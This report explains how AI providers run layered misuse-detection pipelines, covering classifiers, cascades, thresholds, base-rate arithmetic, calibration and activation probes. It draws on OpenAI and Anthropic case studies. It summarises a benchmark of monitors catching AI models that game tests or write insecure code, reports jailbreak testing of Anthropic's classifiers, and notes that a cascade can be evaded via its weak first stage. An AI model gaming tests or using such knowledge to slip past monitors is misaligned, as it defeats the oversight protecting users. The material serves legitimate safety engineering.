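# Layered review pipelines for monitoring misuse of AI models

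## What a layered review pipeline is

A layered review pipeline is a series of checks that a company running an AI model uses to find misuse in its traffic. Misuse here means a person using the model to cause harm or break the provider's rules, not harm that the model causes on its own. Each check, or stage, can clear a case, act on it, or escalate it, which means passing it to a more careful stage. Most companies arrange the stages as a cascade, in which cheap automated tools check almost everything, more expensive tools check only what the cheap ones passed on, and people review the small remainder.

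Review pipelines are layered because of the volume of traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes how the US developer polices its Claude models, reports that the company's automated checks must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Very little of this traffic is serious misuse. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, estimated from real conversations that 99.9534% of the outputs of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would not break its harassment policy, even with no safeguard beyond the model's own training. About one output in 2,100 would break it. The estimate counts bad outputs, not bad requests, so attempts at harassment are probably more common. Plans for a serious attack are presumably much rarer.

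Rare misuse can still involve many accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, under policies that cover both harmful use and matters such as access from unsupported regions. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of those accounts would have taken 1.9 million hours, or half a year for about 1,800 full-time staff, not counting time spent on accounts that turned out to be innocent. Actual review teams can be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that faces millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

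### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose a chatbot user complains about a former employer, then asks when the building is busiest and how its doors lock at night, and finally asks for help with a plan to hurt people there. The user might be writing a novel or might intend to carry out the plan. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes most of the review stages that such a conversation would go through.

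The first layer is the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants them to answer neutral questions about violence, such as historical or educational ones, and to leave out operational detail where necessary. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of classifying the user's intent as good or bad. The question about door locks might therefore get only a general reply. This training only affects how the model responds. The user can ask again, and nobody at the company has yet considered the complaints, the busy hours and the locks together.

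Automated systems also screen the traffic. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists, among other tools. A classifier is a program, often a language model, that sorts content into categories and usually attaches a score. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, which it either instructs or trains further for the task. It can run several during a conversation, each designed to detect one type of harm. Hash-matching software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This finds only images that are already in a database, so Anthropic also runs a classifier to detect new ones. The user in the example uploads nothing, so detection depends on the text classifiers. If one of them returns a high enough score, it raises a flag, which signals that the message, conversation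 or account may involve misuse.

The flagged conversation may then go to a stronger and slower classifier, which could read the whole exchange and detect, for example, that the building is real. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, alongside its simpler tools but gives no order for them, so the sequence here is typical and not a documented account of OpenAI's system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar general practice in which software coordinates several detection methods and routes what they find to a suitable response.

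Account-level analysis adds the context of a user's other conversations. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, which condenses individual interactions into summaries and then examines the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. The company applies it to possible cyber misuse and to "computer use", where Claude operates a computer for the user. It can expose conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. In the example, the account's history might hold six months of draft chapters from a thriller, or three earlier conversations about the same building.

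A person then reads the case. At OpenAI, trained staff assess the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent. The reviewer can find a violation or signs that the user may carry out an act of violence, escalate the case for more detailed human review, lower its priority, or dismiss it. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early account of its enforcement work, describes reviews that staff queue both to decide edge cases and to audit the automated systems.

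OpenAI escalates cases with indicators of serious real-world harm to an in-depth investigation, which assesses the overall level of risk using structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

The response depends on what the review finds. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination of access among the possible measures, and severity and past violations among the factors in choosing between them. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If the conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies law enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) relays OpenAI's own count of over 200 such referrals in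 the third quarter of 2026.

A user who thinks the company made a mistake can appeal. OpenAI may reassess the case with any information the user adds, and it reverses the measure if the appeal succeeds. This reversal is called an overturn. Appeals also give the company information about people it wrongly punished. Misuse that every stage missed produces no appeal, but reports from users and outsiders reveal some of it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a filing under the EU's law on online services, describes user reports and proactive detection as the two pillars of its framework.

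### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

Some of these checks run while the model is still answering, and others run minutes or days later. The timing affects what information each check can use and what it can still prevent.

A check that blocks content has to decide within moments, using only the text that has arrived so far. It also has to use little compute and add little delay, because it runs on ordinary users' traffic. Anthropic describes the engineering problem as processing the full volume while limiting both computing cost and enforcement against benign content. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing guidance Claude receives separately from the user's words. Anthropic stops Claude from responding entirely only in a narrow set of cases. In October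 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs of fixation on violence. Bot Mutiny reported that several such endings may lead to a temporary pause of the account.

Later review can draw on more evidence and use more computing power on each case. The model has already answered by then, however, so a reviewer can close the account or alert someone but cannot take back the answer. A 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic combines real-time classifiers that block uses of concern with more powerful offline classifiers that check for attempts to get around the safeguards.

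Later review also needs a record to work from, which has caused friction with business customers. Many of them had zero data retention, meaning the provider kept no prompts or responses after processing a request. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing espionage and data extortion campaigns that can be detected only across many requests. To limit the intrusion, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them if they are flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Some eligible customers are temporarily exempt from storage, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* the real-time classifiers still apply to all of their traffic. Their requests can therefore still be blocked, but much of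 the later review is lost.

Both companies have since proposed ways to look for patterns without reading customers' data themselves, which changes who does the human review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can hold the stored data, automated tools analyse a rolling window of it, and flags go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic still sees value in having a person check flags to confirm misuse and clear false alarms, but many regulated firms told it that the reviewer had to be one of their own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, which OpenAI keeps for manual review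 and reporting. For other content, the customer would do the contextual reading that OpenAI considered so important in April. This protects confidentiality but may work poorly if the customer is the one misusing the model.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

A stage can review a single message, a whole conversation or an account. Single messages suit real-time blocking because a classifier can score each one as soon as it arrives. Reviewing a conversation adds the sequence and tone of its messages, and reviewing an account adds its history. In this report, account-level review can also cover a group of linked accounts.

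Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example first given to the news outlet Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Neither question is alarming alone, but together they look more suspicious. However, a security professional might well ask both, and a longer history could show that too. Broader context can therefore raise suspicion or provide an innocent explanation, which is why OpenAI describes it as important for telling legitimate activity from misuse.

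The choice of unit also affects counts. One ban may be based on a single image or on hundreds of messages. A company that flags one message in ten thousand may flag a larger share of its accounts, because an active user sends many messages and each could trigger a false alarm. Figures from different companies, or from different stages at one company, are comparable only if they count the same thing.

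### How to describe the performance of a stage

Most classifiers return a score, and the stage flags a case if its score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

Recall and the false-positive rate measure that trade-off. Recall is the share of real misuse that a stage flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems with high recall often refuse harmless queries or slow the service down. Recall is harder to measure in live traffic than the false-positive rate, because an exact figure would require knowing how much misuse went undetected.

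Reviewers experience a stage's precision, the share of flagged cases that really are misuse. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that get flagged. The two are linked by the base rate, the share of all cases that really are misuse. When the base rate is very low, a stage can wrongly flag a tiny fraction of innocent conversations and still send reviewers mostly innocent ones.

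Four factors affect how well the stages work together: thresholds, workload, report quality and adaptation. Thresholds determine how many cases arrive. Workload depends on how that number compares with review capacity, the number of cases that human reviewers can properly assess in a given time. A reviewer with two minutes per case cannot read the history that contextual review depends on. A report to the police based on such a hurried review may not be actionable, meaning that it may lack the detail the recipient needs to identify a place, a suspect or a victim and act. An outside body that receives thousands of reports without such detail has to sort them again.

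Adaptation complicates the other three. People who misuse models change their wording, accounts or timing in response to enforcement, so a threshold that worked well on last month's traffic may work badly on next month's. Immediate responses probably make it easier to adapt, because a user whose request fails at once can guess which words were responsible, while a user who loses an account a week later has much less information about the cause.

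## How a threshold and rare misuse set the number of false alarms

The effect of the base rate on precision follows from a short calculation. Suppose a stage checks N cases. If b is the base rate, bN of the cases are misuse and (1 − b)N are innocent. With recall r, the stage flags brN of the misuse cases. With false-positive rate f, it also flags (1 − b)fN of the innocent ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

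precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

A hypothetical AI service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve serious misuse. Its only classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 900 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 innocent ones. Precision is 900 divided by about 100,900, or 0.9%, so reviewers would read about 112 flagged conversations for every case of misuse they found. At ten minutes each, one day's flags would take about 16,800 hours to read, which is one reason to put a second automated check between the first classifier and the reviewers.

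The classifier is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a conversation is serious misuse almost 900-fold. But that chance starts at 1 in 100,000 for a random conversation, so it remains below 1% for a flagged one. The table shows what the same classifier would do with 100 million conversations at other base rates.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
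| 50% | 45,000,000 | 50,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

From the second row down, the number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all of the traffic is innocent. Precision falls because there is less misuse to find. A classifier can therefore work well for a common violation and poorly for a rare one. OpenAI estimated that harassment occurred in about one in 2,100 outputs from one of its models. At that frequency, these error rates would give a precision of about 30%.

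When misuse is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than raising recall. In the invented service, perfect recall would add 100 true flags a day and raise precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to about 1.8%. At least half of all flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 900 of the 100 million conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.0009%.

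A company does not know its own base rate of misuse, but it can still put an upper limit on its false-positive rate. If a stage flags 100,900 of 100 million conversations, that rate cannot be much above 0.1%. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations, but neither figure measures the classifier's recall.

### Moving the threshold

The error rates in the example belong to one threshold, and the company could choose another. How much it would gain or lose depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of innocent conversations follow a bell curve, and those of harmful conversations follow a second curve of the same width, far enough to the right to give 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Moving the threshold would then have these effects:

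| False-positive rate | Misuse caught, out of 1,000 | False flags | Precision | Chance of misuse just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 743 | 10,000 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 543 | 1,000 | 35% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from the second row to the third removes 90,000 false flags but misses 157 more real cases. Raising it again removes only 9,000 more false flags and misses another 200 real cases. In practice, some innocent conversations, such as a novelist's detailed questions about an attack, may score as high as genuine planning, and a higher threshold would not remove them.

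*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms in 22 language models used as monitors. The benchmark contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models, such as writing insecure code or gaming a test, each paired with a benign example. The results bear only indirectly on misuse by people, but the task is similar because the monitor reads a request and a response and decides whether something is wrong. Miss rates, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54.

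Yang and colleagues give exact results for four of the models with three kinds of prompt. The first asks only for a yes or no, the second also asks for quoted evidence, and the third provides some labelled examples before the case. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Yes or no | With evidence | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
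| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash for evidence halved its misses but raised its false alarms from 36% to 58%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly exchanges one error for the other. This was true of three of the four models, but asking Qwen3-14B for evidence reduced both errors. Adjusting an existing classifier usually involves this trade-off, while switching to a better classifier can reduce both errors.

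Further training can also reduce both errors, at least for a narrow task. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of safety violations in code. Its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of cases in which a model had gamed a coding task, more than it had missed before the training. A company that trains a classifier on last year's misuse could have the same problem with new kinds of misuse.

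The false-alarm rates in this test are far too high for a live service, but they probably overstate the problem. The benign examples answer the same tasks as the bad ones, so they are harder to distinguish from the bad ones than ordinary traffic would be, and the four monitors are well behind the best models of late 2026. The test is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size in a real pipeline.

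### Setting a threshold by cost or by capacity

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the cost of a review with the harm it is expected to avert. Let p be the probability that a case is misuse, H the harm a review would avert if the case is misuse, and c the cost of the review. The case is worth reviewing when pH is greater than c, so the threshold is a probability of c/H.

Suppose a review costs $8 and averts $1,000 of harm on average when the case is real. The threshold is then a 0.8% chance of misuse, which matches the third row of the bell-curve table, with about 10,700 flags a day. The 0.8% applies to the least suspicious case flagged, not to precision, which is an average over all flagged cases. In the second row, precision is 0.9% because some of the flagged conversations are very suspicious, but a case just above that row's threshold has only a 0.05% chance of being misuse.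 Reviewing that case would cost $8 and avert about 50 cents of expected harm.

H covers only the harm that the review can still prevent. If the model has already given a dangerous answer and the user has left, H may be small even though the misuse was serious. The cost c should include more than wages, because having a stranger read their private conversation harms an innocent person, and so does a mistaken ban.

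For the worst kinds of misuse, the cost rule sets the threshold too low to be practical. If a review averted $10 million of harm in each real case, the threshold would be 0.00008%. In the bell-curve example, about 5.4 million conversations a day would exceed it, nearly all of them innocent, and reading them would cost about $43 million a day. The estimate of H would also be very rough, since few companies have enough experience of serious attacks to put a price on preventing one.

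The other method starts from review capacity. The company ranks cases by score, and its staff review as many as they can, starting with the highest. With capacity for about 1,500 reviews a day, the invented service would be in the last row of the table and catch 543 of the 1,000 real cases. This method keeps the workload predictable but doesn't take into account whether the next case is worth reviewing. At this capacity, the first case below the cut-off has about an 8% chance of being misuse, so an $8 review would avert about $80 of expected harm, and the company should hire more reviewers. If the company had capacity for 100,000 reviews, many of them would cost more than the harm they averted.

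The two methods give the same cut-off when staff have time to review exactly the cases that are worth the cost of review. In the example, this happens at about 10,700 reviews a day. Below that capacity, the cut-offs can still match if c includes the value of the case the reviewer could have read instead. For a team that can do 1,500 reviews a day, that raises c from $8 to about $80. The same reasoning applies when a company divides its staff among several queues.

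Both methods also need to put cases in the right order. Ranking by probability is enough only if every case has the same potential harm and takes the same time to review. Otherwise the company should rank cases by expected harm averted per minute of review, which may put a 2% chance of a planned attack well ahead of a 50% chance of spam.

Published guidance contains elements of both methods. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who use its models, suggests human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". Confidence and severity roughly correspond to p and H in the cost rule, but the rule multiplies them, while the guide's wording would also send a severe but very unlikely case to review. The guide also recommends Google's Content Safety API, a tool that assigns a review priority to images and videos. A higher priority means the file is more likely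 to contain child sexual abuse material, so a small team can start with the highest-priority files and stop when it runs out of time.

### Why scores need calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of misuse. For example, 20% of cases with a score of 0.2 should be misuse. A company can check this by having reviewers judge a random sample of cases with scores near 0.2.

The capacity method doesn't need calibration if all scores come from one classifier, because it uses only their order. If every score were ten times too high, reviewers would still see the same cases first. But the cost rule, with a threshold of 0.8%, would wrongly send them cases whose true probability was only 0.08%. The capacity method does need calibration when several classifiers feed one queue. Otherwise, a fraud classifier with inflated scores would push its cases ahead of more probable ones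 from a classifier for violent threats.

Calibration can change when the model behind a classifier changes. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reported that scores from the company's 2024 moderation model represented the probability of a violation more accurately than before and would be more consistent across future versions. OpenAI's current documentation still warns developers that policies based on these scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

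A score may also give the probability that content shows violence, rather than the probability of misuse. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film that receives a violence score above 0.8. The frame does show violence, but the person who uploaded it may be writing a film review. Even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

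A change in the base rate can also make a classifier poorly calibrated. If a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half of the cases are misuse, a score of 0.99 there means odds of 99 to 1 that a case is misuse. In the invented service, misuse is so much rarer that the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.1%. The company can correct for this if it knows the live base rate and if the test cases resemble live ones, but it usually has only a rough idea of either. The correction is hardest to check at low scores. If one case in 10,000 should be misuse at a certain score, reviewers would have to read tens of thousands of conversations to find a few cases of misuse.

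### Why common test scores are a poor guide

Developers often summarise a classifier's quality in a single number, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. The classifier in the bell-curve example has an AUC of 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, but at the second row's threshold it produces over 100 false flags for each true one. AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a large part of all traffic.

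Recall at a 10% false-positive rate has a similar weakness. The same classifier would catch 99.9% of misuse at that rate, but it would also flag 10 million innocent conversations a day. Another classifier with the same recall at 10% might catch much more or much less misuse at 0.01%, a rate at which the service could operate.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because it includes precision, it depends heavily on the share of misuse in the test set. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, F1 is 0.95 on a set that is half misuse and 0.018 in the invented service. F1 also gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm, although at the costs assumed earlier a missed case is about 125 times as expensive as an unnecessary review.

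OpenAI also reports the area under the precision-recall curve for its moderation models. This measure is more sensitive to false alarms than AUC, but it depends on the mix of cases in the test. A classifier that guesses at random would score about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.00001 on the invented service's traffic. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 synthetic training examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. That is a clear improvement on OpenAI's test, but developers cannot use it to work out how many flags to expect each day.

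Small test sets are also a problem. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,505 benign examples in AutoMonitor-Bench, its true false-positive rate on similar cases could be as high as 0.2%, at 95% confidence. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 200,000 false flags a day. A company planning its reviews would learn more from recall at a very low false-positive rate, the number of flags per million live conversations, and the precision of a random sample of those flags.

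### A classifier that flags fewer innocent images

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announced a new classifier that estimates whether an image that is not in any hash database may be child sexual abuse material. OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

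Raising the old tool's threshold would also have reduced flags, but the tool would probably have missed more abuse. The new classifier has about the same recall with fewer flags, so it is better at separating abusive images from innocent ones. If the number of true flags stays constant and total flags fall to 52% of the old total, precision rises by a factor of about 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's estimate that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse as before.

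The estimate does not measure how many of the remaining flags are wrong. If one in ten of the old tool's flags was correct, about one in five is correct now, and false alarms fell by 53%. If four in ten were correct, more than three in four are correct now, and false alarms fell by 80%. The estimate also comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and other services will have different images and a different base rate.

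Early partners measured other quantities. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is its precision for the highest scores only. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This may understate precision, because a company might remove an image without banning the user. SafetyKit, which automates content review, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one type of material, and the workload can't be estimated from it without a false-positive rate.

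According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI gives access to its classifier only to organisations that can check what it flags and send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. ROOST develops free safety software, including a review tool that works with the classifier.

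Average recall can also hide large differences between groups. OpenAI (2026) published a model card describing the classifier's training, test results and limitations. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. On that test, the classifier was between two and a half and four times as likely to miss abuse in those images as in images of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers do not publish comparable figures and may have similar gaps. They also argue that performance data help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

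A lower threshold would catch more of the missed images but also produce more false alarms in all groups. A separate threshold for each group would require software to infer race from an image, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Better training data might narrow the gap without adding false alarms, but OpenAI depends on outside organisations for that data.

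## Combining cheap and expensive automated checks

The single classifier in the running example sends reviewers about 100,900 conversations a day, only 900 of which are misuse. A stronger model might separate misuse from legitimate use much better, but running it on all traffic would be expensive. A cascade avoids most of that cost. The method goes back to Paul Viola and Michael Jones, who in 2001 built a face detector in which simple tests discarded most of an image and slower tests examined what was left.

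Suppose the invented service replaces its classifier with a cascade of two stages. The first stage, a small, fast classifier, checks all 100 million conversations. It has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about a million innocent ones, and clears the other 99 million. A first-stage flag doesn't affect the user. It only sends the conversation to the second stage, a slower, stronger model, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 855 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

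The cascade catches 45 fewer cases than the single classifier, but it removes nine-tenths of the false flags. Reading a day's flags at ten minutes each takes about 1,800 hours instead of 16,800. If the service had instead raised the single classifier's threshold to get down to 10,000 false flags, it would have caught only 743 cases in the bell-curve example.

### Recall, false alarms and cost

Let r1 and f1 be stage one's recall and false-positive rate, and let r2 and f2 be the shares of true and false flags that stage two keeps. The rates multiply:

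recall of the cascade = r1 × r2 = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false-positive rate of the cascade = f1 × f2 = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

Costs add up differently, because every case goes through stage one but only some reach stage two. If the stages cost c1 and c2 per case, and stage one escalates a share q of all cases, then:

average cost per case = c1 + q × c2

If stage one costs 1 unit per item, stage two costs 100, and stage one sends 1% of traffic to stage two, the average cost per item is 1 + 0.01 × 100, or 2 units, compared with 100 for running stage two on everything. Since nearly all traffic is innocent, the share sent to stage two is almost the same as stage one's false-positive rate.

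Stage two never checks the 50 harmful conversations that stage one clears, so even a perfect stage two could catch only the other 950. Only something outside the cascade, such as a user report or a random check of cleared conversations, could reveal those 50. Companies therefore have reason to set a low threshold at stage one and accept many false flags there. The next table shows the effect of moving that threshold, again assuming bell-curve scores, and assuming that stage two always keeps 90% of true flags and 1% of false ones.

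| Stage one's false-positive rate | Stage one's recall | Average cost | Misuse caught, out of 1,000 | False flags sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81% | 1.1 | 730 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 2 | 855 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 99.6% | 11 | 897 | 100,000 |

Escalating 10% of traffic instead of 1% catches 42 more cases, but it makes the cascade more than five times as expensive and adds 90,000 false flags. The false-flag figure is probably too high, because many of the extra conversations would have fairly low scores at stage one, and stage two would presumably clear most of them easily. The company could also reduce false flags by raising stage two's threshold, but this would lose some of the gain in recall.

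### When both stages make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption in the example is that stage two keeps only 1% of stage one's false flags. That figure depends on how often both stages wrongly flag the same conversation. Stage two's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to it, because stage one has already removed the easy cases.

Suppose stage two is the classifier from the earlier example. If it ran on every conversation, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of the innocent ones, or about 100,000 a day. In a cascade, one of these false flags reaches reviewers only if stage one also wrongly flagged the same conversation.

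| Share of stage two's 100,000 false alarms that stage one also raises | False flags sent to reviewers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no more than chance) | 1,000 | 46% |
| 10% (the running example) | 10,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.8% |

If the two stages' false alarms overlap completely, the cascade still saves computing, but reviewers receive as many innocent conversations as they would from stage two alone. Some overlap is likely because questions like the novelist's could mislead any classifier that judges only the text.

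Shared misses are less of a problem in a strict cascade, where both stages must flag a case, than when a company runs two checks in parallel and escalates whatever either one flags. If stage one misses 50 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and stage two would miss 100, the cascade catches 850 when the two stages miss different cases and 900 when stage two would also have missed all 50. Two parallel checks that each catch 90% of misuse would together catch 99% if their misses were unrelated, but only 90% if they missed the same cases.

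### Reusing the model's own computations

Stage one runs on every conversation, so even a small model becomes expensive at scale. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic to find a cheaper check. A language model turns the text it processes into large arrays of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The main model must compute the activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

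Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information on making biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on about 6,500 other harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. A probe that tracked a moving average and used its highest value did better, and roughly matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The team also retrained only the main model's last layer as a classifier, which slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would have added about 25% to the computation required.

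When either method was used as a first stage before the largest classifier, checking took less than a tenth of the compute, without a significant loss of performance. In some settings the two stages together did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, with the first stage clearing many innocent prompts that the largest classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. They inferred this from the overall results and did not measure the overlap in errors directly.

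The cost figures from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The people who wrote some of the harmful test prompts were trying to defeat other classifiers and did not know about the ones being tested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may give attackers a new opening, because a prompt that reliably gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second stage.

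### A cascade on live traffic

Anthropic's next system addressed both compute use and deliberate evasion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's response. The team replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response together with the request. The single classifier was harder to evade but used 50% more compute.

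To reduce costs, the team put a model about a third as expensive in front of the main classifier. This model passes suspicious exchanges to the main classifier instead of refusing them, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test data, along with about 10% of all traffic.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a newer version of the main classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The gain was modest because stage one uses most of the compute. If stage two uses 1 unit per exchange, stage one uses about 0.33, and sending a tenth of the traffic to stage two adds only 0.1. Stage one therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report. Any further large saving had to come from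 reducing stage one's compute, so the team turned to probes.

In their example, which uses two of Google's open models, a linear probe on the larger one would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The smaller one, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The labels used to train such a probe described whole exchanges, but the probe had to give a score while the model was still writing. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that shared beginning. The team therefore weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score at that position before conversion to a probability, and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Positions with low scores then count for little, so the probe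 can rate a shared beginning as harmless and respond once harmful content appears. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual word could not trigger a flag. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best.

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded its decisions without enforcing them.

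| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and response | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and main classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

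On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, the final system would escalate 5.5 million to stage two and refuse 50,000. If the probe acted alone, it would refuse all 5.5 million, but stage two would clear more than 99% of them. The 50,000 refusals would include both correct refusals and mistakes, though at most 2% could be correct if misuse were as rare as in the running example. Having people check all 50,000 would take about 8,300 hours a day.

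Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for its first system of this kind. The improvement is smaller in their table, where the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system, so the probe's main benefit was an eightfold cut in computation.

The evidence on security is weaker. A serious failure here means an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of the other three designs. The team also changed the questions and the testers' payment scheme between rounds. The results support the conclusion that the cheap system was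 not obviously less secure, but they cannot establish that it was more secure.

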